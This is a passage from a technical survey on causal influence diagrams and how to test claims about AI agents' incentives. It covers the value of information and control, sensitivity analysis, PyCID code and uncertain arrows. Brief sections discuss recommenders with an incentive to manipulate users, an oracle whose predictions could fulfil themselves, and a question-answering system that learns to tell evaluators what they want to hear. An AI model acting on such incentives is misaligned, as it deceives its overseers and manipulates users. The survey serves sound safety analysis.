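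One of the survey's examples is a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have happened anyway. To add some invented numbers, suppose sales are worth 150 in December and 100 in every other month, with or without a campaign, and that a campaign costs 20. The analyst knows this and draws an arrow from the month to sales. The firm's graph is the chain month → campaign → sales. The two graphs factor the probabilities differently:

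Analyst: $P(\text{month})\,P(\text{campaign} \mid \text{month})\,P(\text{sales} \mid \text{month}, \text{campaign})$

Firm: $P(\text{month})\,P(\text{campaign} \mid \text{month})\,P(\text{sales} \mid \text{campaign})$

The firm's records show average sales of 150 with a campaign and 100 without one. In the firm's model, a campaign therefore adds 50 in sales and costs 20, so it is best to advertise. In the analyst's model, which is accurate, campaigns have no effect on sales, so it is best never to advertise. There is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on sales in the firm's model but not in the analyst's. An analyst who expected the firm to act optimally under the accurate model would wrongly predict every December that it won't advertise.

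Whether the firm discovers its mistake depends on what it does. If it can afford only one campaign a year and by custom runs it in December, its records will keep supporting its belief. This is an equilibrium in Spiegler's sense because the policy looks best given the data it produces.

With a larger budget, the firm would start advertising every month. After a year, its records would show average sales of about 108 over the 13 months with campaigns and 100 over the 11 without. The apparent gain of 8 is less than the cost, so the firm would stop advertising, which is the right decision even though its graph is still wrong.

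The survey also describes how people can get the direction of an arrow wrong. Voters who see interest rates and prices rise together may blame the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight. But people don't always reason badly about causes. In a standard puzzle about mammograms, they often neglect how rare breast cancer is, but they do this less when they are told that benign cysts cause false positives. Ambuehl and colleagues say that economic research on the consequences of wrong graphs is still largely theoretical.

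### What an agent must know to adapt to new environments

An agent with a wrong graph can succeed in one environment, but will find it much harder to succeed in many. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

They consider causal influence diagrams (CIDs) with one decision and one utility. The decision affects utility only directly, as when a classifier's label affects its score but not the object it classifies. They also assume that no single policy is best in every environment.

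The changes are *local interventions*, which alter a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables. Examples are fixing blood pressure at 1 or adding two degrees to every temperature. The agent also has to cope with random mixtures of these interventions, and with losing some of its observations. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, the agent knows which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. Its regret under an intervention σ is how far it falls short of the best policy for the changed environment:

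$\delta_\sigma = E^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - E^{\pi_\sigma}[U]$

If regret is zero under all these interventions, then for almost all such diagrams the agent's policies determine every arrow and probability among the variables that influence utility. If regret is small but positive, the policies determine an approximate model. This model may miss weak arrows, and the errors in its probabilities are at most proportional to the regret.

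In the earlier football example, the recommender earns 2 for showing a football post to someone whose profile lists football, and 1 for showing another post to anyone else. Half the profiles list football. Suppose the recommender can't see the profiles. Football posts then earn 1 on average, and other posts earn 0.5.

We now tell the recommender that everyone has stopped following football. If being a fan determines the profile, no profile lists football any more, and the recommender should show other posts. If the profile determines who is a fan, the profiles haven't changed, and it should keep showing football. So if the recommender always chooses correctly, we can infer the direction of the arrow from its choice.

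An observer can infer the probabilities from an agent's choices under mixtures of interventions. Suppose someone removes football from each profile with probability 1 − q, and let p be the share of profiles that originally listed it. Football posts then earn 2pq on average and other posts earn 1 − pq, so the best choice changes at q = 1/(3p). An observer who sees an optimal recommender change its choice at q = 2/3 can infer that p is 0.5. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same method, starting with the variables closest to utility and working backwards.

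The phrase "almost all" excludes cases where a variable makes no difference to expected utility because of an exact coincidence in the numbers. The crossed school lottery is such a case, because an optimal predictor behaves identically in the two cities after every intervention.

This theorem does not cover the recommender D → O → U because its posts influence opinions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that affect their environment. A shorter version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm that recovers the rule for every chance variable except those the decision directly affects, so it would not recover the rule for opinion. The algorithm also requires the user to know which variables utility depends on, which is where models A and B differ.

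### What an agent must know to pursue new goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that faces new goals in an unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can have up to n sequential steps. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

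They show how to recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The agent gets a choice between two goals: try the action n times and have it lead to the second state at most k times, or try it n times and have it do so more than k times. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier goal, so the value of k at which it changes its choice indicates P. The error in the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

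$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\dfrac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$

For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

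This kind of generality requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments does. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities usually don't show which one affects the other. An agent could pursue every goal optimally without knowing whether being a fan determines the profile or the reverse. Yet the response incentive (RI) and value of control (VoC) for being a fan depend on the direction of the arrow between the two.

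*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the assumptions by letting the agent randomise and requiring it to do well only on average. It also shows that an agent that can't see the full state needs a memory that distinguishes situations with different prospects. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result in a similar direction.

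But Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of how actions change the state does not generally determine counterfactuals. An agent could therefore pass all these tests, and we still couldn't tell from its behaviour whether an RI exists.

### Whether the theorems single out one model

One could argue that if every sufficiently adaptable agent has to learn the same causal model, that model is the right one for incentive analysis. This is a good argument when models conflict, because if model A is true, a recommender that acts on model B will eventually handle some intervention badly, and so will an analyst who relies on model B.

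The argument doesn't work when two accurate models have different variables, because the theorems start from a given set of variables. Richens and Everitt assume that this set includes all common causes. They point out that such a set always exists, but there can be more than one. They also don't require the agent to handle changes to the set itself.

In the politics and football example, one could test a recommender by calming users about everything at once, or about each topic separately. If it always responded optimally, the first series of tests would support the coarse model and the second the fine one. There is an ICI on opinion as a whole but none on either topic, so the same agent's behavior would support both of the conclusions that seemed to conflict.

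A defender could reply that we should use the most detailed variables to which the agent adapts. This helps predict its behaviour. If the recommender responds correctly when only political agitation falls, an analyst whose model doesn't separate political agitation from other kinds will miss that response. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem requires an agent to represent distinctions that its tasks never test, so how detailed these variables are depends on the tests. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that the appropriate level of abstraction depends on what is useful for prediction and decision-making. And even if the agent represents every topic separately, an engineer may still need to know whether it has an incentive to agitate users overall.

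### Getting the model out of the agent

Richens and Everitt suggest that causal methods for AI safety are more practical than they seem, because designers could extract the necessary causal model from a capable agent. Carey is more cautious in the closing discussion of his 2024 thesis, because real systems can't respond well to every possible change and so may not have a complete causal model. Even if a system has the relevant knowledge, that knowledge may be spread over millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.

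Carey recommends testing whether advanced systems have causal models, and cites experiments with chess and Othello. Richens and Everitt describe the Othello case. Researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data. This is good evidence that the network uses a model of the board, but a board is much simpler than a user's opinions, and the researchers already knew which variables to look for.

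An analyst could also try to infer the agent's model from its choices. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure recovers the agent's model, even if the model is false, provided the agent acts almost optimally *according to that model*. To apply this to the firm with the December campaigns, the analyst would have to offer the firm many different goals and observe its choices.

Asking the agent what it believes is less reliable. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a system that learns to answer questions about the weather from feedback on its answers. Its developers can check answers about temperature but have no measurements of sunshine. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give whatever answer its evaluators would judge correct, and both strategies can get a perfect score in training. The paper proves that no training method based only on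 feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

Designers don't always need the agent's whole causal model. Carey says that to stop a recommender from manipulating its users, designers need either the recommender's model of how posts change users' preferences or a model of how those preferences would develop naturally. Either model would be enough for the kind of training objective that Farquhar and colleagues proposed. But neither is easy to obtain, and the safer system may perform worse than the original.

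Carey thinks causal models of incentives have succeeded in organising safety problems. For example, they show what manipulating a user and tampering with training data have in common. But he calls their use in designing safe systems a partial success at best, because few researchers have applied them in experiments. He also thinks many safety questions depend on how strongly a system responds to something, which the graphical criteria don't measure. He therefore recommends starting from a particular problem, such as making sure people can shut a system down, and using incentive concepts where they help.

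Measuring the strength of RIs and ICIs is a further difficulty, because both compare what would happen in a single case under different interventions. Carey sees less reason to expect agents to know how these outcomes compare, since they can never occur together. He concludes that analysts will have to make extra assumptions about independence or find definitions that are easier to test.

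## Testing an incentive claim against changes in the numbers

The graphical criteria don't measure the strength of an incentive, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Strength depends on probabilities and utilities, which an analyst often has to estimate or guess. Decision analysts handle uncertain numbers with *sensitivity analysis*. They keep the diagram fixed, vary the numbers, and see how the optimal policy and its expected utility change. The same method can test a claim about an incentive.

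### Changing one number

Nielsen and Jensen (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis in influence diagrams*, proposed a general algorithm for determining how sensitive a solution is to a single probability or utility, and how robust it is when several vary together. The single-parameter case is easier because the expected utility of a fixed policy is a linear function of any one probability.

For the mouse from Kenton and colleagues, let p = 0.75 be the probability that it doesn't slip and q = 0.9 the probability that the cheese is on the right. Its chances of getting the cheese are

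$E[U \mid \text{right}] = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70$

$E[U \mid \text{left}] = p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.30$

If q stays at 0.9, going right earns 0.1 + 0.8p and going left earns 0.9 − 0.8p. These are equal at p = 0.5, so going right is best for any higher p.

Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, call the range over which the current policy stays optimal the *admissible interval*. For the mouse, it runs from 0.5 to 1 for p, and likewise for q. In general, a rival policy d draws level with the current policy d* when the parameter has changed by

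$\Delta = \dfrac{EU_{d^*} - EU_d}{s_d - s_{d^*}}$

where s is the slope of each policy's line. For p, this gives (0.70 − 0.30) / (−0.8 − 0.8) = −0.25, which takes p from 0.75 down to 0.5. The nearest crossing on each side marks the end of the interval, unless the parameter reaches 0 or 1 first. (The paper's formula for the interval has the upward and downward changes the wrong way round.)

In one example, a friend can pay for a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of sun is 0.6, and the best strategy is to buy the report and follow it. This strategy stays best while the probability of sun is between 0.44 and 0.84. Outside that range, the friend does better to decide without paying for the report. The range is harder to find with two decisions in sequence. A fast algorithm guarantees that the strategy is best only from 0.44 to 0.67, and rules it out below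 0.44 and above 0.89. A slower search then finds the exact limits.

The result also depends on whether the agent can adapt to the new number. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) distinguishes *open-loop* analysis, which keeps the strategy fixed, from *closed-loop* analysis, which recomputes the best strategy. If the floor gets icier and p drops to 0.4, a mouse that keeps going right gets the cheese 42% of the time, while one that relearns goes left and gets it 58% of the time. Open-loop analysis therefore suits a frozen policy, but a system that its developers will retrain is better suited to closed-loop analysis. Measuring the strength of an instrumental control incentive (ICI) at new numbers also requires closed-loop analysis, because an ICI concerns optimal policies.

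### The strength of the mouse's incentive

The definition of an ICI suggests a measure of its strength:

$S_X = \min_{\pi^*} \max_d \left| E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] - E_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D] \right|$

The measure is the largest change in expected utility that an alternative decision could cause through X. If several policies are optimal, it uses the one for which that change is smallest. The measure is positive exactly when there is an ICI.

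The mouse's choice affects its utility only through its position. If the mouse went right but its position were what it would have been had it gone left, its chance of getting the cheese would drop from 0.70 to 0.30. The strength of the ICI on position is therefore the gap between the two actions:

$S_X = |(2p-1)(2q-1)| = 0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.40$

The table also gives the value of control (VoC), which is what the mouse would gain by choosing its position directly.

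| p | q | Right earns | Left earns | Best action | Strength of ICI | VoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | right | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | right | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.58 | left | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.495 | right | 0.01 | 0.005 |
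| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If either p or q crosses 0.5, the best action flips. The incentive disappears at exactly 0.5, because the mouse then has either no influence over where it ends up (p = 0.5) or no reason to prefer one side (q = 0.5). The incentive returns on the other side of 0.5.

As the floor gets less slippery, the ICI grows and VoC shrinks to zero. An analyst who used VoC to measure how much the mouse relies on influencing its position would rank these cases in the wrong order.

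### Incentives that are present but weak

The mouse's diagram admits an ICI on position, and every choice of numbers produces one unless p or q is exactly 0.5. An analyst can therefore infer almost nothing about the ICI's strength from its presence. The strength is 0.01 in one row of the table and 0.80 in another.

Safety papers can blur the distinction between admitting an incentive and having one. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent so that each action earns only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In its theorem, which rests on the graphical criterion, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent "has" a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. If the diagram is right, the claim about MONA agents holds for any choice of numbers. The claim about ordinary agents should use "admits" instead of "has", because the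 criterion doesn't show that an ordinary agent gains anything noticeable from influencing a particular later state.

A weak incentive may not matter if the learner never detects it during training. Suppose a learner tries both actions equally often and compares their average rewards. A gap of 0.40 reaches twice its standard error after about 11 trials of each action, but a gap of 0.01 takes about 20,000. A mouse would not get that many trials, but a recommender with millions of users would get them very quickly.

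Other considerations can also outweigh a weak incentive. Suppose the effort of going right reduces the mouse's utility by 0.05, p is 0.75 and q is 0.51. Going right improves its chance of getting the cheese by only 0.01, so it goes left. The ICI on its position is still 0.01, but no longer determines which way it goes. The effort moves the value of q at which the best action changes from 0.5 to 0.55, while the incentive is still zero only at 0.5, so an analyst should look for both thresholds.

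A conclusion that a variable has no value of information (VoI) can survive small changes in the numbers. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, the pass rate at the second school, r, was 0.6. The VoI of the school is 0.5 − r if r is between 0.1 and 0.5, and zero for any higher r, so the conclusion of no VoI holds unless r falls by more than 0.1. The conclusion that there is no ICI on the mouse's position has no such margin, because the slightest change to p or q would make it wrong.

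### Changing several numbers at once

Changing one number at a time can miss how the numbers interact. If only one of p and q falls below 0.5, the mouse should choose left, but if both do, it should choose right again. In the last row of the table, the mouse usually slips to the opposite side and the cheese is usually on the left, so choosing right gives the mouse the best chance of reaching the cheese.

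Suppose an analyst knows little about p or q and sets both to 0.5. Changing only p or only q leaves the incentive at zero, so neither seems to matter, but changing both to 0.9 raises its strength to 0.64. Leonelli and Ballester-Ripoll (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks*, vary all the uncertain parameters together and measure how much each contributes to the variation in the result. On a set of benchmark networks, they found that this could give significantly different answers from changing one parameter at a time.

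For small errors, derivatives show which number most needs a better estimate. At the mouse's original values, the derivative of the ICI's strength is 1.6 with respect to p and 1.0 with respect to q, so an error of 0.01 in p changes the strength more than the same error in q. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) computes such derivatives for expected reward in models with over a million states and thousands of parameters. Its method can also find the parameters with the largest derivatives. But derivatives don't show how far away a threshold is, and at p = q = 0.5 both derivatives are zero.

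Another option is to give each number a range. *Evaluating Interval-Valued Influence Diagrams* (Cabañas, Antonucci and colleagues, 2016) replaces probabilities and utilities with intervals, so expected utility is an interval too. Its method rejects a decision only if its highest possible expected utility is below another decision's lowest. If p is between 0.6 and 0.9 and q is between 0.7 and 0.95, going right earns between 0.54 and 0.86 and going left earns between 0.14 and 0.46, so going right is best throughout these ranges.

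This rule is cautious, as the main example shows. An oil prospector thinks a field is empty with probability 0.5, has some oil with probability 0.3 and has a lot with probability 0.2. Drilling would bring −70, 50 or 200, respectively. The best strategy is to pay 10 for a seismic test and drill unless the result is discouraging, which earns 22.5 on average after paying for the test. Drilling without a test earns 20 on average, so the test would not be worth buying if it cost more than 12.5.

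Cabañas and colleagues check this strategy by mixing the probabilities of oil with any other distribution, weighted by ε. Testing remains the best decision until ε reaches about 0.077, when the probability of a lot of oil could have risen from 0.20 to 0.26. Their method guarantees a single best decision only up to ε = 0.0089, which makes the strategy look much more fragile than it is. The method is stricter mainly because it compares one decision's worst case with another's best case, even if no single set of probabilities produces both.

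The same problem would distort estimates of incentive strength. Suppose a recommender's click rate after neutral posts is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and provocative posts always add 0.1 by agitating users. The click rate after provocative posts is then between 0.4 and 0.7, which overlaps the range for neutral posts even though the incentive always has a strength of 0.1. An analyst should calculate the strength separately for each plausible set of numbers and report the range of the results.

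### Reporting a range

*A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) recommends publishing the results of key sensitivity analyses next to the main recommendation, with the range of scenarios examined and any that led to a different recommendation. A report on the mouse could read:

The ICI on position has a strength of 0.40 at the best estimates (p = 0.75, q = 0.9). For p from 0.6 to 0.9 and q from 0.7 to 0.95, the strength ranges from 0.08 to 0.72, and going right is always best. The best action changes if only one of p and q falls below 0.5. These results assume that the arrows are correct.

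The report should also state the unit of the incentive's strength, which here is the probability of getting the cheese. Doubling every utility would double that strength without changing what the mouse does, so a figure without a unit means little.

A wide range isn't always a reason to collect more data. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) discusses the choice between three Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. Some geological factors may greatly affect the probability that erosion exposes the waste without changing which site is best. The paper therefore ranks uncertain factors by how much learning each one before choosing would improve the decision-maker's expected outcome. This is the same calculation as VoI, applied to the model's parameters.

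In safety work, the relevant decision is usually the developer's. Suppose a developer will redesign a system if an incentive is stronger than 0.05. In the mouse report, the strength varies ninefold but never falls below 0.08, so better estimates within those ranges wouldn't change the decision. If the developer's limit were 0.3, better estimates could change it.

### Calculating strength with PyCID

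Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *PyCID*, introduced a Python library for building and solving causal influence diagrams. It applies the graphical criteria for all four incentives, and it can calculate expected utilities once the user supplies the probabilities. This code calculates the strength of the mouse's incentive for several values of p:

```python
import pycid

def strength(p, q):
    cid = pycid.CID([("D", "X"), ("X", "U")],
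                    decisions=["D"], utilities=["U"])
    cid.add_cpds(
        D=[0, 1],  # 0 is left, 1 is right
        X=lambda D: pycid.noisy_copy(D, probability=p, domain=[0, 1]),
        U=lambda X: pycid.noisy_copy(X, probability=q, domain=[0, 1]),
    )
    return abs(cid.expected_utility({"D": 1})
               - cid.expected_utility({"D": 0}))

for p in [0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 1.0]:
    print(p, strength(p, 0.9))
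```

Apart from rounding, the results are 0, 0.16, 0.40 and 0.80. In the code, function arguments have exactly the same names as the parent variables, which is the current convention described on the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page. Examples in the 2021 paper use lower-case names, so they need editing to run.

The user has to write the loop and choose the ranges. PyCID has functions that return the size of VoI and VoC, but Fox and colleagues left the sizes of ICIs and response incentives for a later version. None of the updates listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* adds functions for these sizes or a tool for finding thresholds. According to an Ecosyste.ms record updated in September 2025, the code last changed in September 2023.

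Subtracting one expected utility from the other works for the mouse because its choice affects utility only through its position. In the version of model A where provocative posts also put some readers off, the click rate was 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D, so the same subtraction would give the total effect of the posts, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The ICI on opinion has a strength of 0.3, because users who saw provocative posts but stayed calm would click at a rate of 0.4 rather than 0.7. PyCID can calculate this using separate interventions on the posts and the opinion.

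Response incentives are harder to test because PyCID describes each variable by its probabilities given its parents, so it can't represent the difference between the plain and crossed school lotteries. Fox and colleagues say PyCID will need to support structural causal models to measure these incentives.

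## Testing an incentive claim against changes in the diagram

Methods such as those of Bhattacharjya and Shachter assume the arrows are correct, but people often disagree about them. There seems to be no published sensitivity method for the arrows of a causal influence diagram (CID). The closest thing is a remark in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues that incentive analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible structures. But an analyst can build such a method from the graphical criteria, and it often requires checking only two diagrams.

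### Two diagrams instead of many

Suppose the analyst knows which nodes are decisions and utilities, and what the agent observes. The remaining arrows fall into three groups: certain, possible and excluded. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, sort arrows in the same way when estimating the size of causal effects. To test an incentive claim, the analyst then:

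1. draws a *smaller* diagram with only the certain arrows, and a *larger* one that also has all the possible arrows;
2. runs the criterion for the incentive on both;
3. concludes that no diagram in the range admits the incentive if the larger one doesn't, and that every diagram admits it if the smaller one does;
4. goes through the diagrams in between if the two verdicts differ.

This works because adding an arrow can't remove an admitted incentive, unless the arrow is an information link. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) on the smaller diagram is also a SCIM on the larger one, with functions that ignore the extra parents. The agent still observes the same things, so it has the same policies to choose from, and any incentive the SCIM has on the smaller diagram remains on the larger one. Value of control (VoC) can grow but not shrink, because the controller may use the extra parents.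 *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* (Taeb, Guo and Henckel, 2025) places one graph below another if every model of the first is also a model of the second.

The criteria give the same result. If a path is open in the smaller diagram, it's open in the larger one, because the path is still there, the known nodes are the same, and a collider with a known descendant still has one. Every requisite observation stays requisite, so the minimal reduction loses no arrows, and directed paths also remain.

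A new arrow can place a variable downstream of the decision, which makes its value of information (VoI) undefined. Comparing VoI between the two diagrams is therefore valid only if the variable isn't downstream of the decision in the larger diagram.

For example, the two analysts disagreed about whether gender affects the education a student gets at a given school, so the larger diagram has an arrow from gender to education and the smaller one doesn't. Both diagrams admit a response incentive (RI) on race and neither admits VoI for race, so these conclusions hold whichever analyst is right. Adding the arrow changes the results for VoI, RI and VoC on gender from "no" to "yes", so only the conclusions about gender depend on evidence about teaching.

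A "yes" for every diagram shows only that each diagram admits the incentive. In a particular SCIM, adding an arrow can remove an incentive. In the politics and football example, the recommender would have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on political opinion if its posts didn't also agitate users about football.

### A recommender with three uncertain arrows

Suppose a recommender observes a user's interests and chooses posts. The interests affect the user's later opinion and clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the time the user spends on the site. The analyst is certain about all of this but unsure about three other arrows: posts → opinion, time → opinion and opinion → clicks.

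The smaller and larger diagrams are enough to settle two of the ICI verdicts. The smaller diagram has the path posts → time → clicks, so all eight diagrams admit an ICI on time. Even the larger diagram has no path from posts to the user's original interests, so none of the eight admits an ICI on those. The larger diagram admits an ICI on opinion but the smaller one does not, so the analyst has to list the diagrams to settle that verdict.

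| Posts → opinion | Time → opinion | Opinion → clicks | ICI on opinion | VoC of opinion | VoI of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no | no | undefined |
| no | yes | no | no | no | undefined |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | undefined |
| no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | undefined |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | undefined |
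| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | undefined |

An ICI on opinion requires the arrow from opinion to clicks and at least one of the other two arrows. An analyst could therefore rule out the ICI by showing either that the arrow from opinion to clicks is absent or that both of the others are. VoC depends only on the arrow from opinion to clicks.

Three of the eight diagrams admit the ICI, but the probability that the true diagram is one of them depends on how likely each arrow is. If the analyst gives the arrow from opinion to clicks a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.5, and treats the arrows as independent, that probability is 0.9 · 0.75, or about 0.68.

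Listing the possible diagrams takes little computation when few arrows are in doubt. Ten possible arrows give 1,024 diagrams, and the PyCID library from Fox and colleagues can run the criteria on each one. The analyst can also skip many diagrams, because if a diagram admits an incentive, so does every diagram that adds arrows to it. For the ICI on opinion, the analyst only needs to find the two smallest sets of possible arrows that produce it, {posts → opinion, opinion → clicks} and {time → opinion, opinion → clicks}. Listing every conceivable diagram is infeasible. Taeb and colleagues put the number of graphs in one of their classes at more than $10^{30}$ for only 13 variables.

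Padh and colleagues face a harder version of this problem because they want numerical answers as well as yes-or-no ones. They look for the smallest and largest causal effect that any permitted graph implies, given the data. When there are too many graphs to list, they search with gradient-based optimisation. Their method assumes that the data include every common cause.

### How many arrows away

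Taeb and colleagues define a distance between graphs and use it to measure how robust a statistical adjustment is to mistakes in the graph. A similar measure for a "no incentive" verdict is the smallest number of added arrows that would overturn it. For the ICI on opinion in the recommender's smaller diagram, that number is two.

The measure is informative about systems that designers have made safe by removing an arrow. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that answers questions and earns a reward for being right. Its answers can change the world. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, for example, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy is to toss a biased coin after each question:

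- On heads, people read the answer, and the reward is 0 whatever happens.
- On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine compares it with the truth and awards 1 or −1.

An ICI on the state of the world requires the path answer → world → reward. The diagram for heads lacks the second arrow and the diagram for tails lacks the first, so neither admits the incentive. Adding the missing arrow to either diagram would change this conclusion. For example, if an employee sometimes looks at the answers on tails, the diagram for tails needs the first arrow and then admits the ICI. An engineer who relies on this design should spend most of their effort checking that nobody can see those answers.

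### Arrows of unknown direction

Sometimes the analyst knows that two variables are connected but not which affects the other. Drawing the arrow both ways would create a cycle, so no single larger diagram can include both directions. The analyst has to list the possible combinations of directions, discard any that produce a cycle, and run the two-diagram test on each of the rest.

Padh and colleagues give an example with four variables. They are sure of the arrows $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_3 \to X_4$ and $X_4 \to X_2$, but not whether $X_1$ affects $X_3$, or whether there is an arrow between $X_1$ and $X_4$ in either direction. Treating each of the three uncertain arrows as present or absent gives eight combinations. Two have arrows both ways between $X_1$ and $X_4$, and a third has the cycle $X_1 \to X_3 \to X_4 \to X_1$, which leaves five acyclic graphs.

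In the earlier football example, the diagram admits an RI and positive VoC for being a fan under only one direction of the arrow between being a fan and the profile. Whichever way the arrow points, the diagram admits an RI on the profile and no VoI for being a fan, since the recommender already sees the profile. An analyst can report these last two conclusions without knowing the direction.

To rule out an ICI quickly, the analyst can draw every doubtful arrow in both directions, ignore the cycles, and look for a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. If there is no such path, no acyclic version of the diagram has one either. If there is one, it may use the same connection in both directions, which no acyclic version allows, so the analyst still has to list the acyclic versions.

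### Why information links need separate treatment

Adding an information link gives the agent new policies, so the argument about ignored parents no longer applies. A new link can remove incentives as well as add them.

In the university example, high school affects the grade only through education. If the university gave its model each applicant's education, the high school would no longer have VoI. A new link can also remove RI and VoC. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to stay fit. The system can't observe the user's physical activity, so it relies on a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram admits VoI, RI and VoC for the step count (better tracker firmware would be valuable, for instance). If the system could observe physical activity directly, the step count would add no useful information, and all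 three would disappear.

Adding a link can add an incentive. For example, let Y be a one-bit message and X a one-bit key, each set by a fair coin toss. The encrypted message is C = X xor Y, and an agent earns 1 for guessing the original message. If the agent can't see C, it guesses right half the time with or without the key, so X has no VoI. If it can see C, it still guesses right only half the time without the key, but with the key it can work out the message every time. Observing C therefore raises the VoI of X from 0 to 0.5. C is a collider between the key and the message, and the new link makes C known to the agent, which opens the path between them. Everitt and colleagues use chains of such colliders to prove that the VoI and RI criteria can't be improved.

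Changing the information links does not affect the ICI criterion, because a directed path that starts at the decision never uses an arrow into the decision. For the other three incentives, the analyst should repeat the whole procedure for each plausible set of information links.

Engineers usually know a system's official inputs, so there may be only one such set. But the 2019 paper points out that when a diagram only approximates reality, an agent may find a way to directly observe something that is hidden in the diagram, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards. If that is a serious possibility, the analyst should include a set with the extra link.

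### What data can settle about the arrows

Data can move some arrows out of the "possible" group. In the simplest case, X and Y are independent of each other, but each is correlated with Z. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the only three-variable diagram that fits this pattern is X → Z ← Y. This assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no effects cancel exactly.

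Several diagrams usually fit the same data. Two diagrams are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences among their variables, which happens exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *v-structures*. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. Three variables connected in a row, A – B – C, with no v-structure, could be A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C. Background knowledge can narrow this down. If A comes before B in time, the first arrow must be A → B. The second must then be B → C, because C → B would create a v-structure.

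If all the diagrams in an equivalence class have the same information links, the VoI criterion gives the same result for each of them, because it depends only on the independences they share. RI and VoC, however, can vary within a class. The two versions of the football example are Markov equivalent, but only one of them admits an RI on being a fan.

For ICIs, data can determine the first half of the required path, from the decision to the variable. Since the information links are known, every other arrow at the decision must point away from it, so the same variables are downstream of the decision in every diagram in the class. Which of those variables affect utility may still differ between diagrams. Suppose posts affect both a user's opinion and time on the site, only time affects clicks, and an arrow of unknown direction connects opinion and time. If opinion affects time, the path posts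 → opinion → time → clicks admits an ICI on opinion. If time affects opinion, no directed path runs from opinion to clicks, so there is no ICI on opinion. The two diagrams are Markov equivalent, and showing posts at random would not distinguish them.

Measuring one more variable might show whether opinion affects time on the site or time affects opinion. Suppose the company knows which newspaper each user reads, and the newspaper affects opinions but has no direct effect on time. Readers of different newspapers who see the same posts will then generally spend different amounts of time on the site if opinion affects time, but not if time affects opinion.

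Real data often settle less than this. For instance, the diagrams of models A and B aren't Markov equivalent, yet the logs weren't enough to tell them apart. Independence tests are also unreliable. Cinelli and colleagues call even a single test of conditional independence a notoriously difficult problem, and discovery algorithms run many of them on the same data. Padh and colleagues say that the results often depend on arbitrary settings and thresholds.

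It is therefore safer to keep a doubtful arrow as "possible" than to exclude it because a test found nothing. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) compares the effects of false and missing arrows on a method for tracing faults to their root causes. With the true graph, the method scored 84% and 88% in two runs. Adding 50% more arrows, all false, gave 84%, while deleting half of the true ones gave 76%.

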